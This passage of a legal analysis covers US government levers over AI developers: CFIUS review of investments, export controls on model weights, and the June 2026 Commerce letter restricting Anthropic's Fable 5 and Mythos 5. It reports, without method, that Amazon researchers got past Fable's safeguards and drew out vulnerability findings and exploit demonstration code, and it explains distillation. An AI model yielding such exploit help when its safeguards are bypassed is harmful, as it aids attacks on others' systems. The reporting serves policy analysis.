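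An AI developer might face similar bargaining over foreign investment. MGX, a fund backed by Abu Dhabi, invested in OpenAI in 2024, and the state funds of Qatar and Singapore joined Anthropic's funding round in September 2025. These investments alone don't make either company subject to CFIUS, since much depends on what rights the investors received.

If a Gulf state's fund buys 3 per cent of a developer and gets only shares and a financial return, CFIUS probably has no jurisdiction. If the fund also gets a board observer, and the developer counts as a sensitive business, CFIUS can review the investment. It could require the developer to deny the fund access to its weights and unreleased research, appoint a government-approved security officer and admit auditors. It could also require the fund to give up the observer seat.

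Officials would have more trouble using the review to make the developer drop its limits on how the Pentagon uses its models. Conditions must address a national security risk that arises from the transaction, and the developer had those limits before the fund invested. If officials argued that a foreign state could use its board access to encourage the developer to withhold models from the American military, that risk would justify curbing the fund's influence but not rewriting the usage policy. The developer might still accept the condition if it badly needed the money, and it would then be unlikely to challenge the condition in court.

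Past foreign investments can also give the government leverage. CFIUS can review a covered transaction years later if the parties never notified it. Once CFIUS has cleared a deal, it generally can't reopen the review unless the parties gave false or incomplete information or seriously broke their agreement with the government. In a forced sale, the fund would have to sell its shares to another investor, so the government would not own them. The developer would lose a backer, and other foreign funds might hesitate to replace it.

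None of these measures is available against a developer whose funding involves no covered transaction. Selling subscriptions abroad or hiring foreign researchers doesn't give anyone a stake in the business, so CFIUS can't cite either to appoint a director or demand a golden share. Officials who object to how such a company trains or sells its models can't intervene under section 721 until a foreign investor seeks control or the kind of access that makes a smaller investment reviewable.

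## What can the Commerce Department forbid or require of an AI developer under the EAR?

A developer with no foreign investors can still come under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) if it sends its model weights abroad or lets a foreign researcher open them in its own offices. As of December 2026, it can usually do either without a licence, because Commerce removed the only control list entry for weights in November. But officials can impose a new control in several ways, one of which requires only a letter. A company that then needs a licence may have to accept conditions on how it runs its business.

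### Five questions

An exporter works out whether it needs a licence by asking five questions.

1. Is the item subject to the EAR? Nearly everything in the United States is, and so is anything of American origin, wherever it is now. Some foreign-made items also count, because they contain controlled American parts or because somebody made them with American technology or equipment. Published technology and software generally don't count, and neither do items that another department alone controls, such as weapons under ITAR.
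2. Is it on the Commerce Control List? Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), in which a letter shows the kind of item: D for software, for example, and E for technology. An item that is subject to the EAR but has no entry of its own is called EAR99.
3. Is anyone exporting it? Sending an item out of the country is an export, and so is releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside it. Moving an item from one foreign country to another is a reexport. Changing its user or use within a foreign country is a transfer.
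4. Does the destination, user or use require a licence? A listed item needs one for the countries its entry specifies. An EAR99 item usually needs one only for an embargoed country, a restricted recipient or a forbidden use, such as missile development.
5. Does an exception apply? If not, the company applies to BIS, which consults the Defense, Energy and State Departments. Under the regulations they should settle the application within 90 days or refer it to the President.

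Model weights don't fit clearly into the EAR's definitions of software or technology. The regulations define software as a collection of programs, but weights are numbers that do nothing until a program uses them. They define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and it isn't obvious what that item would be for weights. The classification affects whether a developer can share weights with its foreign employees, because the deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not object code, the form of software that a machine runs. If weights counted as object code, a developer could show them to foreign employees in the United States without making an export.

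### Weights sent abroad, opened in California or published

If a developer copies its weights from Virginia to its own servers in London, that is an export, even though the weights stay within the company. But no entry on the list names model weights, so they are probably EAR99 and the developer doesn't need a licence. The same would be true of a sale to a company in Brazil, and even of a sale to many commercial buyers in China if the buyer wasn't on a restricted list and the developer had no reason to know of a forbidden military or intelligence use.

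The Commerce Control List already covers technology for developing "intrusion software", which defeats a computer's protections. Officials might argue that this entry covers a model good at writing such programs, though BIS has published no rule applying it to a model. In the developer's favour, sending or storing technology or software with strong end-to-end encryption isn't an export, unless the company deliberately stores it in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo. This exclusion would cover an encrypted backup in London, but probably not a copy that the developer decrypts there to run the model.

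Suppose a researcher from India, working in San Francisco on a temporary visa, opens the weights. If the weights are technology under the EAR, the developer has made a deemed export to India. BIS goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, and it doesn't count US permanent residents, refugees or people granted asylum as foreign persons. EAR99 technology needs no licence for India, so the researcher can keep using the weights. If Commerce listed the weights for every destination, the company would need a licence or an exception before she opened the file, even though she and the file were both in California. It is less clear whether the rule covers an employee who only types questions into the model, which became important in the June dispute with Anthropic.

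Published open weights aren't subject to the EAR. Under 15 C.F.R. 734.7, unclassified technology and software are "published" once they are available to the public "without restrictions upon" their further dissemination, and posting them on an open website is enough. Anyone may then send the weights to China, and a developer generally doesn't need permission to publish them. Weights might not count as published if the developer lets people download them but forbids them to share the file. Commerce could narrow the exclusion, as it has for some encryption software and for files used to make guns on 3D printers. A broader change would raise free speech objections, and it wouldn't recover copies people had already downloaded.

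### Five ways to impose a new control

The Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce amend the control list without seeking comments first. An entry applies to everyone who has the item it describes, so companies can read it and plan accordingly. However, officials must define the item well enough to separate dangerous models from ordinary ones.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can temporarily control an unlisted item by placing it in the 0Y521 series. It needs the agreement of the Defense and State Departments, and the item must give a significant military or intelligence advantage or be controlled for foreign policy reasons. Exporting the item then requires a licence for every country except Canada. The control lasts a year, and BIS can extend it twice. In January 2020 BIS used the series for a narrow kind of AI software, which trained neural networks to find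 objects in satellite and aerial images. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests that BIS could do the same for frontier models once it has identified the technical features that concern it, so that every developer would know which models were controlled.

Congress created a third route in 2018 for "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Under 50 U.S.C. 4817, the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments take part in a continuing process to identify these technologies. They must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how a control would affect US research and whether it would stop the technology from spreading. The process must include public notice and comment. Commerce then imposes controls and may start with interim ones, "such as by informing a person that a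 license is required".

The government can read this as permission to write to one developer now and publish a regulation later. The developer would answer that interim controls apply only to technology that officials have already identified, and that officials can't identify it without inviting comments. In November 2018 BIS asked for comments on 14 broad fields, including AI and machine learning, so officials could claim they had met that requirement. But people responding to a notice about whole fields couldn't comment on a particular model that didn't yet exist. The developer has the better argument if officials can't point to a later document that identifies the technology. But if officials had to finish the whole process first, the power to impose interim controls would be of little use in an emergency.

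Part 744 of the regulations controls exports by their use or recipient. It can require a licence for an item that isn't on the control list, such as when the exporter knows, or is aware of a high probability, that the item will help to build missiles or serve a hostile state's military intelligence. This part also contains the Entity List of restricted foreign companies and institutions. According to Reed Smith (2025), BIS warned in May 2025 that these catch-all rules could apply to chips used to train AI models. The rules suit cases where officials are worried about particular recipients, but they are a poor basis for keeping a model from all foreigners.

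Officials can move fastest with an "is informed" letter. Several Part 744 rules allow BIS to send one when a transaction carries an unacceptable risk of a forbidden use. BIS can give the notice orally and confirm it in writing within two working days. The recipient then needs a licence, so the letter has the effect of a ban until BIS grants one. Competitors can keep selling the same item unless they receive a letter too.

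Chip companies had received such letters for years before Anthropic did. In August 2022 BIS told Nvidia and AMD that they needed licences to sell their most advanced AI chips to China, and that October it published general rules covering such chips. This fits the pattern Just Security describes, in which a private letter comes before a public restriction. In April 2025 another letter stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with the published limits, and the company warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion. HSF Kramer (2026) reports that BIS is using these letters more often.

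The chip letters are good precedents for imposing controls by letter, but weaker precedents for controlling models. A chip is plainly an item, shipping it abroad is plainly an export, and the letters concerned particular countries. A letter can't extend the EAR to something the regulations don't already cover, so a developer can still argue that what it supplies isn't a controlled item or that nobody is exporting it.

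### The rise and removal of category 4E091

The Biden administration chose the control list for its own attempt to control model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created ECCN 4E091, in the technology group, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Biden had used the same threshold for reporting. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) estimated that this was about twice the number of operations used to train the most advanced models at the time, so the entry wouldn't yet have covered any of them.

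The entry required a licence for every country, but BIS left several things out:

- open-weight models;
- closed models trained with less computing than it would take to match the best open-weight model, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved;
- closed versions of open models, unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of the total, whichever was higher;
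- deemed exports to permanent regular employees of companies from the United States and 18 close partners.

For an open model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the 25 per cent threshold was 5 × 10²⁵ operations. A company could have added that much private training before the rule covered its version, which is far more than fine-tuning normally takes.

Companies headquartered in the partner countries could receive weights under a licence exception if they stored them securely and kept them out of China and other arms-embargoed countries. BIS would normally have refused licence applications to send weights to anyone else. The rule also applied to foreign developers, so if a French company trained a model above the threshold on controlled American chips, its weights were subject to the EAR. The rule's text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), also warned cloud providers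 that they might be aiding a violation if they helped a company from outside the partner countries train such a model and the company then exported the weights without a licence.

| Transaction | Under the 2025 rule, if enforced | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer sends covered weights to its London office | Licence exception, if storage is secure | Usually no licence |
| Developer sends them to a Brazilian company | Licence needed, normally refused | Usually no licence |
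| Developer's permanent employee from India opens them in California | No licence | Usually no licence |
| Anyone sends published weights abroad | Not controlled | Not subject to the EAR |

Companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. The web version of its statement, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), "announced a rescission", but the PDF version said, more accurately, that Commerce had "initiated" one. A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule remained legally in effect. It also found that the promise not to enforce it was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted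 to Congress.

By then BIS had already tried once to complete the repeal. It sent the White House a final rule on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the November chip rule removed 4E091, and Holland & Knight lists the rule on foreign-made weights and the licence exception among the other deletions.

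A developer that sent covered weights abroad between those dates could in theory still face a claim. Pillsbury (2026), writing before the removal, noted that the government has five years to bring a case under the Export Control Reform Act. The risk is probably small, because officials would struggle to punish a company for relying on their own public announcement.

The November rule doesn't replace 4E091 with another entry for models, but it may affect a developer that uses data centres abroad. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of BIS's measure of processing performance, or about 760 high-end chips at the conversion rate Perkins Coie used for the earlier rule.

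BIS also counts some indirect use. Holland & Knight notes that the preamble covers a data centre whose customer comes from an unrestricted country but is "providing SI models to" a company from a restricted one. SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. If an American developer rents chips in Malaysia to serve a model to Chinese-owned companies, its chip supplier or data centre operator may need a licence, so either will want to know who the developer's customers are. WilmerHale doubts that existing law authorizes every part of this rule, because BIS earlier asked Congress for a bill on remote access, which hasn't passed.

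### What officials can ask for in return for a licence

The Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce attach conditions to a licence and suspend or revoke it. Officials can therefore use a power to prohibit exports to influence how a company operates. Recent rules on chips and weights show what they might ask of an AI developer:

- Security. To use the 2025 licence exception, companies had to store weights in a facility that met government guidelines on cybersecurity and personnel.
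- Customers. In January 2026 BIS set conditions for selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China, and the text in the Federal Register requires the buyer to screen its customers and prevent unauthorized remote access.
- Quantity. The same rule limits a product's total shipments to China and Macau to half of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States.
- Testing. An independent laboratory in the United States must check the chips before they leave, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).
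- Reporting. Under the November rule, suppliers that use the exemption for American-owned data centres in five countries must send BIS detailed monthly reports.

License conditions can also apply to staff. When BIS licenses a deemed export, it typically approves a particular person's access to particular technology and expects the employer to block that person's access to the rest. For a frontier developer, this could mean that officials approve which foreign researchers work on which model.

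How far Commerce can direct a developer through licence conditions depends on how much of the business needs a licence. Suppose a developer has 600 researchers, 200 of them foreign persons, and earns 40 per cent of its revenue abroad. If it needs a licence only to place model weights in one Gulf data centre, it can reject the conditions and build somewhere else. If it needs one before any foreign person can access or use its newest model, refusing the conditions could mean losing a third of its researchers' work on that model and all of its foreign sales. To get the licence, it might agree to outside testing, a staged release or a government-approved customer list, which would also affect what it offers Americans.

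The statute places some limits on licence conditions. Under 50 U.S.C. 4811, officials should use export controls only to the extent necessary to protect national security or to further foreign policy significantly. A condition that model weights stay in a guarded facility is easy to justify. It would be much harder to justify a condition that the developer drop its limits on the Pentagon's use of the model, because the Pentagon's use of the model at home doesn't make the export any safer. The government could point to the broad wording of its power to set conditions, and a company that badly needed the licence might agree anyway. Refusing would be riskier because courts have limited power to review export decisions.

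### Nvidia's payments for permission to sell

The Trump administration went further in August 2025 and asked Nvidia and AMD for money. The companies agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China, including sales of the H20, which the April letter had stopped. Later that month Nvidia told investors that officials expected the payment but had not published a regulation requiring it.

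Congress had apparently ruled out such payments. Under 50 U.S.C. 4815, officials may charge no fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. If officials require a company to promise payment before they approve its application, the payment is surely connected with their consideration of it. The government could argue that the statute bars only administrative charges, and that Nvidia was sharing the profits of a licence rather than paying for its application to be reviewed. But the ban would mean little if officials could avoid it by charging for approval.

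The Constitution also forbids any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State". In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court held that the government couldn't collect a harbour charge on exports, because the charge depended on the value of the cargo rather than on the services the port provided. A share of revenue is open to the same objection, since it also depends on the value of the goods. The government's best reply is that a tax is compulsory, but Nvidia agreed to pay. It could add that chips made in Taiwan and shipped directly to China aren't exports from any state.

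No court has ruled on the 2025 arrangement, and the companies had little reason to sue, since winning might have cost them their licences.

The administration then found a safer way to collect its share, through an import tariff. President Trump announced in December that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to China if the government received 25 per cent. On 14 January he imposed a 25 per cent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips under a separate trade law. The next day, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the licensing terms, including testing in the United States. A chip made in Taiwan therefore owes the tariff when it arrives for testing, before it leaves for China. Opponents could call this a disguised export tax, but the government can argue that it is taxing an import.

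That method wouldn't work for a model trained in the United States, because there is nothing to import. If officials wanted a share of a developer's foreign revenue in exchange for a licence, they would need something like the 2025 arrangement, which would raise both legal problems again. To rely on the Constitution's ban on taxing exported "articles", a developer that sold only access to its model would also have to show that the ban covers an online service.

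### Penalties

A developer can be fined far more for disobeying an export control than the $10,000 for disobeying Title I of the DPA. Wilfully violating the Export Control Reform Act or the EAR is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and individuals can go to prison for up to 20 years.

BIS can also impose civil penalties without proving that the company meant to break the rules. The maximum penalty for each violation is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. Congress set the fixed sum at $300,000, and the inflation adjustment of January 2025 raised it to $374,474. If 200 foreign employees each opened controlled weights once without a licence, and BIS treated each occasion as a separate violation, penalties at the fixed sum would total nearly $75 million. In 2023 the disk drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for shipping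 drives to the Chinese company Huawei without licences.

For a frontier developer with billions in revenue, losing the right to export would be worse than a fine. BIS can revoke a violator's licences and bar it from taking part in exports subject to the EAR. It can also pursue other companies that knowingly store, use or service an item after an illegal export. A cloud provider that learned its servers held illegally exported model weights would therefore have a strong reason to stop running the model, even if its contract with the developer required it to continue.

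## What happened when the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter restricting two models that people around the world were using over the internet. Commerce withdrew the restrictions 18 days later, before any court had decided whether export law covers that kind of use.

### From release to shutdown

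Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that American and British government testers tried to get around Fable's safeguards before the launch.

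Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of those safeguards, and the government learned of their report. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model and that the company refused. According to the think tank CEPA, Anthropic says officials gave it a 90-minute ultimatum with no technical details and never genuinely sought its cooperation.

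The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) carries Bloomberg's account of the text. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company needed a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". The requirement covered deemed exports and applied until further notice. Lutnick explained how to apply and warned of criminal and civil penalties, but didn't say why the restriction was necessary.

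Lutnick had required a licence but had not ordered a shutdown. American citizens and permanent residents could lawfully have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An IP address shows roughly where someone is but doesn't reveal their nationality, so blocking foreign countries would still have left many foreign persons in the United States with access.

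Even innocent mistakes could have brought large civil penalties. Suppose 100 million people used Fable, and a nationality check wrongly let through one in every 100,000, or 1,000 people. If Commerce counted each as one violation, the maximum penalty at the fixed sum per violation would be about $374 million. Within hours, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. Its older models remained available.

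### How dangerous was the fault?

The government has never published a technical account of the risk. In a passage that Rozenshtein quotes, Sacks said that the jailbreak, the method of getting past the safeguards, enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks described the order as a last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 gives this concern some support. The company says the model can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable is the same model with more safeguards, so a complete failure of those safeguards could give the public the same abilities. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials were also worried some partners who already had Mythos were too closely linked to China.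 These partners reportedly included a South Korean telecommunications company. This worry may help explain why Lutnick restricted Mythos as well, although the Amazon report was about Fable.

Anthropic argued that the actual failure was much smaller. Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says that when it repeated the work with less capable models, many of them found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese developer, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the restriction kept little from China that it couldn't already get. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would open up a wide range of harmful abilities at once.

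Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in playing down the fault. It showed the research to Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert, who also concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity, according to CEPA. The government's best reply is that officials had to act without full information. A minor failure within days of launch might mean that a serious one was coming, and an attack could happen while officials waited for proof.

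But that reasoning applies to other developers too. Anthropic suspects nobody can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and it warned that applying the same standard across the industry would stop almost all new releases. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Just Security notes that this led some people to suspect officials were targeting Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon.

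### How the restrictions ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at Commerce on 15 June, and daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, this time to Tom Brown, the company's chief compute officer. Lutnick wrote that the safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The letter removed the licence requirement for more than 100 American companies and agencies named in an annex, for their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees.

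Lutnick left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. For a few days, foreign researchers at Anthropic could therefore work with the version that had fewer safeguards but still needed a licence for Fable 5, which had more. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list of approved organizations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

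Commerce ended the remaining restrictions with another letter on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as announcing that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn". His wording covers both models and every kind of export, although some later accounts call the withdrawal a partial reversal. Anthropic restored general access to Fable on 1 July. It restored Mythos more cautiously, starting with the American organizations approved on 26 June. It kept coordinating with the government about its other partners, although it no longer needed a licence to serve them.

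When the Commerce Department withdrew the restrictions, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on protocols for these and future models, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026). He reserved the right to reconsider if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments".

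These commitments aren't licence conditions, because there is no longer a licence. Breaking one wouldn't automatically violate the export regulations, but Commerce could send another letter. That threat matters to a company preparing to go public. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic had recently filed for a stock market listing, after a May funding round that valued it at $965 billion.

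Anthropic also promised officials early access to its most important new models and their safeguards, staff to work with government testers, and computing power for their research. Some of this extended work the company was already doing. Anthropic also trained a new filter that, by the company's own figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The new filter interrupts harmless coding requests more often than the old one did, so the dispute over exports left American customers with a more restrictive product.

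### Could a rule on military intelligence cover every foreigner?

Lutnick cited two legal authorities. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), lets BIS require a licence for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user or serve a military-intelligence purpose in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The second, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

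The government can argue that the first rule covers diversion as well as direct sales to the named countries. A Russian intelligence unit, for example, might use a front company in Dubai or recruit an employee of a legitimate customer in Germany. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on that ground "without precedent".

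The risk of diversion would justify requiring a licence for customers with suspicious ownership, or for countries that intelligence services often use as intermediaries, but it is a weak reason to require one for a nurse in Brazil. Almost anything can pass from one person to another, so if that possibility were enough, neither the list of countries nor the word "specific" would limit the rule much. American citizens could also pass on a model's answers, yet the letter didn't restrict them. A court could reasonably uphold the letter for the named countries and for suspicious customers, and reject the rest.

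Section 4817 has no list of countries, so it could support a wider restriction. But when Commerce decides how strict a control should be, the section requires it to consider which countries already face export restrictions and who is likely to use the technology. Commerce also hasn't publicly cited any document in which the departments identified models like Fable as an emerging technology.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one. According to S&P Global (2026), he said "is informed" letters, unlike licences, don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy Departments.

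His answer works for section 744.22(b), which BIS can use by itself, but less well for section 4817, which gives the other departments a part in identifying the technology. If Commerce relies on section 744.22(b) to avoid that process, it is bound by that rule's limits, even if its letter cites both provisions.

### Is using a model over the internet an export?

Commerce can use neither authority unless someone has exported, reexported or transferred something. Its case is strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who can open the model weights, and weaker for customers, who receive only answers to their questions. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes what crosses the border as access to a capability rather than possession of a technology.

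BIS had addressed similar services in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. In 2009 it advised that renting out computing capacity wasn't subject to the regulations, because the provider wasn't "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The 2011 opinion concerned foreign administrators who worked for a cloud provider. Mayer Brown reads the three opinions together to mean that remote use of software isn't an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. The industry has relied widely on the opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June.

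The government could reply that BIS wrote these opinions years before anyone could ask an online service to write attack code. BIS may also change its mind, because it wrote the opinions to answer particular companies' questions and they are not regulations. Still, BIS based them on whether the customer received anything controlled, which did not depend on how powerful the software was.

For foreign persons inside the United States, the dispute is about what counts as a "release". Under the regulations, letting someone inspect an item counts only if the inspection reveals technology or source code. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS explained in a 2016 rule that "theoretical or potential access" isn't enough. The deemed-export rule also leaves out object code, even though someone with a copy of it has the whole working program, while a Fable customer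 has a copy of only the conversation.

Commerce could answer that a model's replies can reveal much of the model. In distillation, a rival sends the model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek and others of doing this. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reverse engineering, in which skilled programmers laboriously reconstruct source code from object code. Access to object code doesn't count as a release of source code just because someone could reverse engineer it, so access to a model shouldn't count as a release of its technology just because someone could distill it.

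Distillation may be cheaper and more effective than reverse engineering, so the comparison is imperfect. But distillation produces a different set of weights with some of the same abilities, and it takes far more queries than an ordinary customer sends. The risk of distillation is a good reason to investigate accounts that send millions of systematic queries, but not to treat a Canadian who uses Fable to check a contract as receiving controlled technology.

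Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that some of the models' answers are themselves controlled technology. If a model gave a foreign user instructions for developing a controlled cyber tool, the instructions might meet the regulations' definition of technology, and the company would clearly have released them. This is probably the government's best argument about dangerous answers, but it fits the June letter poorly because Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and didn't name any controlled item that their answers would help to build.

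To defend a complete ban under this theory, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably block the controlled answers, so the case would depend on the disputed facts about the jailbreak. A developer with good filters could also argue that it needed no licence for the rest of its model's output.

The government might argue more simply that a frontier model is technology, however people use it. The definition of technology includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown traces that wording back to at least 1996, long before AI models like these. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless argues more broadly that these controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. That argument explains why Congress might want Commerce to have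 the power, but it doesn't show what Anthropic sends abroad when its model answers a question.

The Harvard essay suggests that the regulations might not cover the models because they are widely disseminated software. This is a weaker argument for Anthropic, because Fable's customers can't copy the model or pass it on, and opening a service to the public isn't the same as publishing the software behind it.

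### The bill that would let Commerce control remote access

On 12 January 2026, five months before the letter, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) by 369 votes to 22. The bill would give Commerce the power it later claimed in the letter. At the time of the vote, BIS did not consider cloud computing services to be exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

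The US House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would add remote access to the activities that Commerce can control under the Export Control Reform Act. It covers a foreign person who uses a network connection to reach an item elsewhere, even if nothing leaves the server. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains that before controlling such access, officials would have to determine that using the item could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

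Opponents of the June order can ask why Congress would need this bill if Commerce already had the power. The bill's Senate sponsors, Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden, acknowledged in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (McCormick's office, 2025) that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address remote access". The government can fairly reply that an unpassed bill is weak evidence of what an earlier law means, and that Congress sometimes spells out powers officials already have. BIS itself had supported the bill, though, which would be harder for the government to explain.

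Even if the bill became law, it might not cover remote access to a model. The House version probably would, as long as the model was subject to the export regulations. The Senate version, S. 3519, covers the use of rented computing infrastructure to reach items on the Commerce Control List, according to PRIA's *Remote Access Security Act*. No entry on that list names AI models, and a subscription to a finished model isn't ordinarily a rental of infrastructure. The think tank IAPS, in its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, considers the Senate definition too narrow even for the bill's main purpose of stopping Chinese companies from renting advanced chips.

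The Senate hadn't passed the bill by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. Like the DPA bill, it will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January.

### What Congress and a customer did about the order

On 18 June, House Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter published by Liccardo's office (2026). They asked what evidence showed a risk of military-intelligence use, and whether other models, including those with published weights, had the same abilities. They also asked whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem and what it would take to lift the order. They requested answers by 26 June, but there is no public record of a reply.

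At the July hearing, Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Kessler about a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler declined to confirm or deny the report, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and came from an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was responsible for assessing models.

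Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may have thought so and still found a dangerous gap. But if Anthropic has described CAISI's view accurately, Commerce needs to explain why a fault in such safeguards justified restricting every foreign user.

Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, since the President's June executive order only asks companies to submit new models for review voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". His answer suggests the letter also served as a warning to the rest of the industry. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, though no public order required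 it to.

Anthropic didn't challenge the letter in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Some of its programmers are Canadians who work from Canada. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", because it couldn't recover the time it was losing to competitors.

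Legion asked the court to cancel the order and to suspend it while the case continued. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and had violated the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and the Administrative Procedure Act. IEEPA is relevant because it exempts "informational materials" from certain controls, and section 4817 applies the same exemption to controls on emerging technologies.

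The government could have answered that Legion's American staff lost access because Anthropic chose to switch Fable off for everyone. It couldn't say that about the Canadian programmers, because the letter covered them directly. But Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, which left the judge with little to cancel. Legion could argue that the dispute isn't over because Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions. No ruling had become public by early December.

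No later letter restricting a particular model has been made public, although an unpublished one could exist. The general rule that followed in November deals with chips and servers. Unlike the June letter, it involved other parts of the government from the start. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote it.

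The government may cite that rule as evidence that export law can apply to remote services. But BIS attached the new control to the supply and use of physical chips, and did not adopt the June letter's broader claim that a company exports a model whenever it lets a foreigner use it. Developers therefore still have no published standard for when a model's abilities, or a fault in its safeguards, would lead Commerce to require a licence.

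## What would change if an AI model were treated as a weapon under ITAR?

Commerce based its June order to Anthropic on the EAR. The State Department's rules for weapons, the ITAR, are stricter, but the department hasn't publicly applied them to any general-purpose AI model. If it did, the developer would need permission for more of its work than under the EAR and would have less chance of overturning the decision in court.

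### How an item becomes a weapon in law

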